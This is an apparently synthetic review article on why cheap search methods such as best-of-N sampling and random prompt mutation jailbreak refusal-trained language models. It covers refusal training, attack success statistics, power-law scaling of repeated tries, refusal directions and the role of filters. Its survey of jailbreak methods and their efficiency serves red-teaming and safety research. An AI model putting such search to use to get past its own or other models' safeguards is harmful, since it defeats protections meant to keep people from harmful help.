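# Why cheap search gets past refusal training, and what this shows about the geometry of refusal

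## How models are trained to refuse, and how search looks for exceptions

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. It works well on plainly worded requests and less well on unusually worded ones. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks take skill to write, but researchers have also found many by crude search, which uses no gradients or insight into the model. A program changes the request at random, submits it, and repeats until the model complies. Researchers still disagree about why this works, and the answer bears on how models represent refusal internally.

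A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of token probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

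The sampling temperature $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours the top token, because the softmax is applied to the logits divided by $T$. Suppose there are only two possible openings, a refusal and a compliant one, and the refusal's logit is higher by 4. At $T=1$ the compliant opening has a probability of 1.8%. At $T=2$ it has 12%, and at $T=0.5$ about 0.03%. At temperature zero the program always takes the top token.

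### Training a refusal

A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. These include some abilities that its developers would rather it did not use on request. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. They train it to refuse through imitation, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, and often combine these methods.

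For imitation (supervised fine-tuning), people or other models write refusals to a set of harmful requests. Developers mix these pairs with ordinary requests and helpful answers, and training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ is the target response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next target token. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) puts a weight $\alpha$ on the harmful examples and $1-\alpha$ on the harmless ones; a larger $\alpha$ buys safety at some cost in usefulness. A little refusal data goes a long way. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments, a mix with about 5% refusal examples is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Too much safety data has its own cost, as *RISA* (2026) notes: the model starts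 to refuse harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same request. In safety data, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes it, the chosen response $y_c$ refuses and the rejected response $y_r$ contains the harmful content. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

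Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. Unlike imitation, this method therefore uses the harmful answer directly in training.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward function scores them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Training raises the expected reward minus a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty discourages degenerate text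 and also limits how far safety training can move the model.

OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models with deliberative alignment, in which a model first learns to imitate reasoning that consults a written safety policy and then goes through reinforcement learning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a different training target, used for GPT-5. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a safe partial answer can earn more than a bare refusal. When a model trained this way doesn't refuse, it hasn't necessarily given harmful help.

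The training method affects how often a model gives harmful answers, even when the starting model is the same. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters by plain imitation, by imitation with written-out reasoning, and by the preference method ORPO. They then tested the models on a fixed list of 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 34.3% of the prompts after plain imitation, 6.7% after imitation with reasoning, and 1.2% after ORPO. The differences were much smaller for Qwen3-8B (7.4%, 4.3% and 3.8%). The training data did not match exactly, because ORPO needs paired answers and had 11,179 prompts, while the other methods had 20,000. A fixed list is also a much weaker test than a search.

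Some refusals don't seem to come from refusal training. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tests on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without harmlessness safeguards, which still occasionally refused dual-use or harmful biology tasks.

### Search with and without feedback

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who has a forbidden request $P$, submits a modified prompt $P'$, and succeeds if the response is on topic for $P$. The attacker cannot see the model's weights but can choose each $P'$ based on earlier responses. To turn this into a search problem, one must specify which changes to the prompt are allowed, how to score a result, how the score guides the next try, and how many tries the attacker gets.

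Best-of-N sampling makes N independent random variations of the request and counts a success if any one works. The program scores each response yes or no and uses the score only to determine when to stop, so earlier results don't affect later attempts. Repeated sampling is simpler because it leaves the prompt unchanged and relies on randomness in how the model samples its response.

Random search, by contrast, repeatedly makes a random change to its current prompt, scores the result, and keeps the change if the score improves. The score has to be graded, because nearly every early attempt fails and a yes-or-no verdict would be of little use. It could be, for example, the probability that the model gives to a compliant opening, if the interface reveals token probabilities, or a rating on a scale. Evolutionary search also needs a graded score, but it keeps a population of prompts, changes and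 recombines them, and selects the best for the next generation. This uses more queries per step but makes the search less likely to get stuck around one poor candidate.

Gradient-guided search uses the model's weights to compute how the score would respond to small changes in the input, so one calculation gives estimates for a great many token substitutions. Random search needs a query for each substitution it tests. Computing gradients requires access to the target model's weights, or to a substitute model whose jailbreaks happen to work on the target model too.

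Feedback can matter far more to a search than the quality of its proposals. Random guessing takes a million tries on average to open a combination lock with six wheels of ten digits. If a display shows how many wheels are right, a search can turn a random wheel to a random new digit and keep only the turns that raise the count. This opens the lock in about 130 tries on average, even when every wheel starts wrong.

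Random search does better than guessing only if prompts closer to compliance score slightly better than prompts far from it. The way the score varies with the prompt (or the weights) is called the loss landscape. On a flat landscape, every near miss draws the same firm refusal, so the score can't guide the search. Best-of-N sampling doesn't use a score to choose its next prompt, so when it succeeds, exceptions must be common enough to find by chance. Random search can succeed even when exceptions are very rare, as long as the score improves as prompts get closer to them.

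### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers after one attempt at each. ASR@N is the share that it answers at least once in N attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASR@N counts requests rather than attempts, so anyone can raise it by making more attempts. If a request gets through with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it gets through at least once in N attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p=0.01$ and $N=392$, that is 98%. The 392 comes from a comparison they re-examined, in which one attack scored 89% with 392 responses per request and a gradient-guided attack scored 31% with one response per request.

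OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same quantity from the defender's side, counting the model as successful over n attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. The attackers in that test react to the model's answers over several turns, so each attempt is itself a small search with feedback.

Few teams can read every response by hand, so most use an automated judge, usually a classifier or another language model, to decide from the request and response whether the attack succeeded. These judges make mistakes. The one in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors were safe responses counted as successes. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), agreement on whether a response was a full answer was 84.5%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*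 (2026) compared judges on identical responses and found systematically different success rates. A dedicated classifier counted too many successes, while general language models missed real ones.

Errors of this size matter more as N grows. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of marking each refusal as a success, then after 100 tries per request the measured ASR@100 would be about 63%, even for a model that never complied. Real errors probably cluster on particular requests, which reduces the effect, but a high ASR@N at large N is weak evidence until someone has read a sample of the successes.

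### Activations and directions

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer $l$ and token position $i$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

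In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes the result. Each layer adds to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the value of that vector at a given layer and position. The model computes the logits from the final layer's activation.

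This example of a direction uses activations with two numbers instead of thousands. Activations average $(4,5)$ for harmful requests and $(1,1)$ for harmless ones. The difference in means is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction of length one, $\hat{r}=(0.6,\,0.8)$. A harmful request with activation $(5,5)$ has a component of $0.6\times5+0.8\times5=7$ along $\hat{r}$. Subtracting $5\hat{r}$ moves the activation to $(2,1)$, close to the harmless average. Directional ablation subtracts the whole component, giving $(5,5)-7\hat{r}=(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$.

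The difference in means shows only that the model represents the two kinds of request differently. Ablating the component along that difference tests whether it causes refusal. If the model then answers a request it previously refused, the refusal depended on that component. A refusal direction is one along which moving the model's activations makes refusal more or less likely.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are approximately linear, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are. The weak form is enough for experiments on refusal. The strong form has known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) cites as a circular representation.

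### Prompts, activations and weights

Arguments about refusal often slide between three spaces. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort methods by what they change: prompting changes the input, steering changes the activations, and fine-tuning changes the weights. Prompts are discrete, with no half-way point between two tokens. Activations are continuous, but a search over prompts can reach only those activations that some prompt produces, whereas a direct edit can go anywhere, including places where no text would ever lead. The weights fix the map from prompts to activations for all prompts at once. (An experimenter can also build a steering edit into the weights, which blurs the line a little.)

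The distance between two prompts does not determine the distance between the activations they produce. Changing one character in a prompt may move the activations a long way or hardly at all. Even if ablating a single direction removes refusal, successful prompts may not work by moving activations along that direction. Testing whether they do requires measuring how those prompts change the activations.

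Crude search may succeed for any of four reasons, and more than one may be true. First, each attempt may have a small chance of getting past refusal, so enough attempts will eventually succeed. Second, refusal training may change too little of the model, leaving its ability and readiness to comply almost intact. Third, refusal may depend on so few internal directions that many unrelated changes of wording happen to disturb them. Fourth, refusal may fail as other learned boundaries do, because training examples cover a small part of the possible inputs and the boundary lies close to ordinary inputs or is misplaced where examples are missing.

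## What cheap search has achieved against refusal training

The claim that cheap search reliably gets past refusal training has three parts: that search sometimes succeeds, that it succeeds on almost every request, and that it takes few resources. The first is beyond serious doubt. The other two held for several leading models of 2024, but there is much less evidence that they hold for the strongest models of 2026.

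### Random changes against the models of 2024

The simplest search uses no feedback and very few tries. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models, most of them small and open-weight. They gave each model 25 randomly altered copies of each of 450 harmful prompts. The models ran at temperature zero, so any gain had to come from the changes to the prompts. For the families with explicit safety training (Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2), the largest rise in the attack's success rate was between 11 and 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

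Changes scattered through a prompt tended to work much better than a block of random characters inserted in one place, and larger models tended to be safer. A classifier judged the answers. To keep its mistakes from adding up over 25 tries, Vega and colleagues counted a prompt as broken only if more than a set share of its answers passed. They chose that share using human labels on 1,220 examples. The gain is therefore probably real, but it falls far short of success on almost every request.

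*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) allowed 400 times as many tries and got very different results. The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and sent up to 10,000 randomly altered but still readable versions of each to the leading commercial models of the time. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers read every one it flagged as harmful. The table below gives the share of requests that each model answered at least once. The costs include the fees for using GPT-4o as judge.

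| Model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | Cost at 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $3,428 |

When asked once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none, so nearly all of the success on those two models came from the search. On GPT-4o, 100 tries got answers to half the requests and cost about $9. Gaining another 40 percentage points took a hundred times as many tries and as much money.

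The search succeeded on almost every request with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still refused half of the requests after 10,000 tries. Hughes and colleagues had switched off the Gemini interface's optional safety filter, so that figure reflects the model alone. Much the same requests were hard on most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The bar for success was fairly low, because any information relevant to the request counted, however incomplete, but the researchers describe most of the successful answers as comprehensive.

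The prompts that the search found were much less reliable than the search itself. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted them at the same temperature, the prompts drew a harmful answer only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Luck in sampling clearly contributed to the search's success, but so did the changes in wording. On three of the models, 500 altered tries got answers to 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 unaltered repeats. The approach also worked on other kinds of input. On GPT-4o, 7,200 tries succeeded on 56% of requests drawn as images, compared with 87% of text requests for the same number of tries.

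Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, resisted somewhat better. OpenAI's o1-mini answered 69.2% of the requests within 3,000 tries, against nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini. The 2025 version of Hughes and colleagues' paper lists o1 among the models that the method gets past.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) went further by combining a hand-written template with random search guided by feedback. The attack succeeded on all 50 requests tested against models including Llama-3-Instruct-8B and GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as the judge.

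### Where crude search is the less efficient choice

A method can succeed after many tries but still waste effort, so comparing methods fairly requires a common unit of effort. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) use FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. They compare optimisation-based attacks, genetic search, sampling, and self-refinement, in which a language model rewrites the prompt. They fit each record of success against computation with a saturating exponential, a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off at a ceiling.

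Prompting-based methods tended to be more successful than optimisation-based ones with the same amount of computation. To find out why, Wang and colleagues started both kinds of method from the same state, and the prompting methods' rewriting steps made better progress. This is probably because a language model can change the apparent purpose of a request in one step, whereas a search by small mutations has to reach such a change by chance over many steps. Misinformation was also typically easier to elicit than other harmful content.

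An attacker who pays by the query, or who risks losing an account, will care more about the number of calls to the target model than about computation. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks on that basis, using 200 HarmBench requests and at most 100 calls per request. One was a tree search, in which an attacker model writes several variants of a prompt and develops the most promising ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the tree search had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N. After 100 calls, best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

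Best-of-N, which uses no attacker model, averaged an 81.3% success rate across five models at 100 calls. It beat six of the seven methods that do use an attacker model. The seventh, which rewrites the request and wraps it in a scenario, averaged 98.7%. It needed about 4 calls to the target model per request, compared with about 42 for best-of-N, but it also made many calls to the attacker's own model. Two of the three sets of fixed, hand-written templates also beat best-of-N on average, with no more than eight tries per request.

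So crude search is a poor choice when calls to the target are scarce, or when someone has already found a disguise that works. It makes more sense for an attacker who can make many calls but has no skill and no second model. The results are also reasonably close to the older ones. He and colleagues got 54.5% on GPT-4o after 100 calls, compared with 49% in the table above, even though they used a different judge and slightly different requests. On OpenAI's two newer open-weight gpt-oss models, best-of-N reached 92% and 71%.

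### How the models of 2026 fare

Little seems to have changed for mid-sized open-weight models. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), about 10,000 tries per prompt were enough to get past refusal on most prompts. The paper also disputes the earlier account of how success grows with the number of tries. Special training can make search less successful, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 98% to 14% at 7,200 tries. *Escaping Alignment* leaves out frontier models because of the compute required and because the providers' terms of service forbid such tests.

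Outside testers have found much lower success rates against frontier models, and the rates vary widely between developers. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of jailbreak methods raised Qwen3-Max's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 11.1%, while the rate for the Claude models stayed close to zero.

Claude models did less well in a larger test. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 harmful requests to test Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful. Six fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Tree search, with at most three rounds of rewriting, succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1.

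The tree search by He and colleagues succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls to Llama-3.1-8B. The requests and judges were different, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that succeeding with few calls is a good deal harder on these models than on a small open one.

Franco's results neither prove nor rule out that 10,000 tries would succeed on almost every request to these models. Franco's fixed disguises, at six tries per request, succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8, so they got past it on at most 1% of the 7,826 requests. If every request had the same 0.17% chance on each independent try, 1,000 tries would succeed on 82% of them. If instead a few weak requests accounted for all the successes and the rest had no chance, 1,000 tries would add almost nothing. Franco found that just over half of the tree search's successes against each Fable model came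 in the first round, and concludes that further rounds bring diminishing returns. But three rounds are too few to settle which case is closer to the truth.

Robustness also didn't rise steadily from one release to the next. A single persuasive rewrite, without search or feedback, succeeded on 0.4% of requests for Fable 5 and 7.6% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase. Success rates also varied widely by subject. With both attacks pooled, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 45.6% on requests about psychological manipulation, compared with 8.2% overall.

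Fable 5's low success rate under tree search includes attempts that got no reply, which made up about 44% of its attempts across these two attacks. Among the attempts that did get a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. In a small sample that Franco read by hand, roughly a fifth of the confirmed successes opened with refusing or cautionary language and then supplied the requested material.

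The success rates depend heavily on the judging rule. For Opus 4.8, the pooled rate is 10.4% if one judge's vote is enough and 1.4% if all five must agree. The true rate could be higher than the reported one, because the panel judged only answers that an automatic scorer had already flagged.

Other counts also suggest that attacks now take more effort, but less directly. 0DIN, which tests models against a catalogue of known attacks, found 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to the model before it had finished. Known attacks are also the easiest for a developer to train against. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a test of repeated attempts from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. An adaptive attack with 200 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus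 4.8. That test concerned prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that the model reads take over its behaviour. Resistance to prompt injection may not carry over to harmful requests from the user.

### Whether the credit belongs to the model or to filters

Developers now use filters alongside their models. These are separate classifiers that check requests, answers or the model's activations and block what looks harmful. When a search fails because of a filter, the failure provides no evidence about how the model itself represents refusal.

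The clearest sign that models are becoming harder to jailbreak comes from attacks by human experts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of requests, in this case about biological misuse. This took them 10 minutes with an already public attack on the earlier system, and more than 7 hours with a new attack on the later one. They have nonetheless found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a later one, for GPT-5.5, worked on all the malicious cyber queries that OpenAI had supplied.

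The institute attributes the later system's greater robustness to the effort that companies put into safeguards, which covers training, filters and the quick repair of known holes. Greater intelligence does not seem to be the reason, since scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition. Davies (2025), who works at the institute, gives figures in *State of Jailbreaks* that help to separate the effects of these safeguards. On the same model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours and one for other harms took about 10 minutes. If generally better refusal training were the reason, jailbreaks for other harms should have become harder too. The gap suggests safeguards aimed specifically at biology. Filters fit that description well, although a developer could also direct extra training at biology.

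Franco's results show a similar pattern. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests for Opus 4.8, but on only 0.6% for Fable 5 and 1.1% for Fable 5.1, a much sharper drop than in most other subjects. Anthropic deliberately gave its cyber classifiers for Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin, so they also block some harmless requests. Franco did not set out to test filters and saw only the text the interface returned, so could not always tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal. Filters may therefore account for some of the improvement on cybersecurity and some of the empty replies.

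The best evidence for improvement in the model itself comes from OpenAI. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques, after putting much of its effort for GPT-5.6 into the surrounding filters. If each try had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to avoid a refusal, instead of 2 or 3. That difference is substantial for a person typing prompts but trivial for a program that makes thousands of attempts. Real tries are not independent, and an answer that isn't a refusal need not be harmful, so getting a useful answer probably takes more tries than this. On the other hand, OpenAI also checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and a model may well do better against known attacks than against new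 ones.

Filters can be very effective by themselves. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built an open-source set of input and output classifiers that cut the attack success rate to 0% on one of their two datasets. But once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run it without the filters. The Frontier AI Trends Report describes much slower progress in protecting open-weight models, though part of the reason is that anyone with the weights can also easily remove the refusal training. Automated search can get past filters too. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a fully automated method has beaten Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which human testers had earlier attacked for more than 3,700 hours with only one complete success.

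## The view that repeated tries succeed because refusal is never certain

The simplest explanation for why crude search succeeds is that refusal is never certain, whatever the mechanism behind it. A program samples each response at random, and the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. A model that nearly always refuses a request therefore still has some chance of answering it, and anyone who asks often enough will get an answer. If this is the whole explanation, success depends on the number of tries and hardly at all on how each one is worded.

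Almost any model that samples its responses has some chance of not refusing a request, although some sampling programs discard the least likely tokens, which can reduce a small chance to zero. Whether repeated tries succeed depends on how large that chance is. A search of 10,000 tries is likely to succeed if the chance per try is one in a thousand, but very unlikely to if it is one in a trillion.

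### How small chances add up

If each independent try gets a harmful answer with the same probability $p$, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. For $p=0.1\%$ this gives 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. After 10,000 tries, the chance that every one has failed is about 1 in 22,000. Someone who tested this model with a single try would see a refusal 99.9% of the time and could easily conclude that the model was safe. Only the product $pN$ matters, so training that makes $p$ ten times smaller forces an attacker to make ten times as many tries.

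Experiments on small models have found that refusal varies enough between tries for repetition to be useful. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one of these types of response.

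Responses varied by far the most for requests to reproduce copyrighted text and hardly varied for requests about self-harm. Some of the variation came from the measurement. Even at temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of requests changed category from one seed to another, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and an inconsistent judge. But 20 refusals out of 20 are weak evidence of a firm refusal, because a request with a 10% chance of an answer on each try would still have a 12% chance of being refused all 20 times.

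The most direct test of the view is to repeat the same request unchanged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, did this with Llama 2-7B, drawing 100 responses to each of 50 harmful requests at the software's default temperature. With one response per request, none of their three automatic judges had counted any successes. With 100, a judge that only checks for missing refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request, and a stricter judge did so for half of them. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that refusal training suppresses harmful answers without ruling them out, but they call this a hypothesis, partly because some of the apparent successes were incoherent.

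Larger models show the same pattern. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and estimated the probability that each query would get harmful information from models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many queries that seemed to fail had a small chance of success, often below 1%. In most of these experiments, they computed the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text. This takes much less compute than sampling thousands of responses, but it is only a proxy for the chance of a useful answer.

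The largest of these probabilities also grew predictably with the number of queries. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. An attacker who varies the query can succeed even if a typical query fails, because only the best of a large batch has to work.

### When some requests are harder than others

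With a single $p$ for all requests, success would shoot up to nearly 100% over a fairly narrow range of $N$. Real curves climb much more slowly, because some requests are far harder than others. If $f(p)$ describes how $p$ is spread across requests, the share still unanswered after $N$ tries is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over that spread:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp.$$

A convenient choice for $f$ is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}/B(a,b)$, where $B(a,b)$ is the constant that makes the total probability one. Multiplying this density by $(1-p)^N$ only raises the second exponent, from $b-1$ to $b+N-1$, so the integral is another Beta constant divided by the first:

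$$\frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,b)}=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(a+b+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the last step holds for large $N$. The result is a power law, in which the unanswered share is proportional to a fixed negative power of $N$. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives the same kind of law for repeated attempts at coding and maths problems, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for jailbreaks.

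Feng and colleagues use $a=0.4$ and $b=4$ in a simulation. With these values, the average chance of an answer is 9.1% per try, and the constant $\Gamma(4.4)/\Gamma(4)$ is 1.69. After $N=100$ tries, the unanswered share is $1.69\times100^{-0.4}=0.27$, so about 73% of requests have been answered. The answered share rises to 89% at $N=1{,}000$ and 96% at $N=10{,}000$. These figures are close to the results of Hughes and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini. Each tenfold increase in tries leaves about 40% of the remaining requests unanswered, so reaching 99% would take about 370,000 tries. If every request had the average chance of 9.1%, 100 tries would leave fewer than 1 in 10,000 unanswered.

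Hughes and colleagues found an approximate power law in their data without explaining it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this should be surprising, because $(1-p)^N$ falls exponentially for any one request. They reanalyzed the same data and confirmed that the individual curves were exponential and that the power law appears only in the average.

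After $N$ tries, requests with $p$ well above $1/N$ have almost certainly been answered, and those with $p$ well below $1/N$ almost certainly haven't. The unanswered share is therefore roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$. If the share of requests with $p$ below $x$ shrinks in proportion to $x^{a}$, the unanswered share shrinks in proportion to $N^{-a}$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the unanswered share follows a power law in $N$ if and only if the distribution of $p$ follows a power law near zero.

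(Strictly, they study $-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N)$, which is nearly equal to the unanswered share once most requests have been answered.)

Llama 3 8B was an exception in those data, because the search's success rate against it rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the lack of very hard requests. The search got an answer to every request within its budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests remained to slow the rise in the average.

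The result implies that a power-law curve shows how difficulty varies across requests, but not how a model refuses any one of them. Two models with quite different internal mechanisms would produce the same curve if their chances of complying on each try were distributed the same way across requests.

### Forecasting from a hundred tries

If the view is right, the results of a modest number of tries should predict the results of many more. Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They fitted a Beta distribution to 100 tries per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points across the 12 combinations.

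The obvious alternative is to use each request's observed success rate as its $p$. This method's predictions were off by 12.04 points on average, because it sets $p$ to zero for any request with no successes in 100 tries and so predicts that the request will never succeed. The Beta fit allows for the likelihood that many such requests have a chance below 1%. For random changes to the text of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, the actual success rate at 1,000 tries was 92.6%, while the observed-rate method predicted 77.2% and the Beta method predicted 89.4%.

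The same experiments show that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of tries grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse on the first try than a language model trained to write adversarial text. They had overtaken it by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries their success rate was 93%, against 75% for the trained attacker. This is easily explained if each attack's chance of success varies between requests. The trained attacker probably has a good chance on some requests and almost none on many others, while random changes have a modest chance on most. A ranking of attacks or defences based on one try per request can therefore be wrong for an attacker who makes many tries.

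The unanswered share shrinks more slowly when the exponent $a$ is smaller. (Feng and colleagues write the opposite at one point, but that contradicts their own formula.) They note that the fitted values depend on the attack, model, judge and set of requests, so the values are not constants of the model. Any random mistakes the judge makes are also included in $p$.

Extending a straight line through the first few points of a log-log plot can give badly wrong predictions, for reasons Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the errors differ in size. The early part of the curve may also reflect a different group of requests from the later part.

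For example, suppose that the share of requests still unanswered after $N$ tries is $0.9N^{-0.8}+0.1N^{-0.2}$. The first term dominates at the start, so a power law fitted to the values at $N=1$ and $N=10$ predicts that 0.18% of requests will remain after 10,000 tries. The true figure is 1.6%, about nine times as many, because the second term accounts for nearly all of the requests left by then. Kazdan and colleagues avoid some of these errors by fitting a Beta distribution to the counts of successes and failures, as Feng and colleagues do.

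### A possible crossover to exponential growth

If success always followed a power law, the last few requests would be very expensive. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that this can change when the attacker adds specially crafted text to the request. Without the added text, the unanswered share followed a power law, $CN^{-\nu}$, in the number of sampled responses. With it, they found

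$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N},$$

in which the exponential factor eventually takes over.

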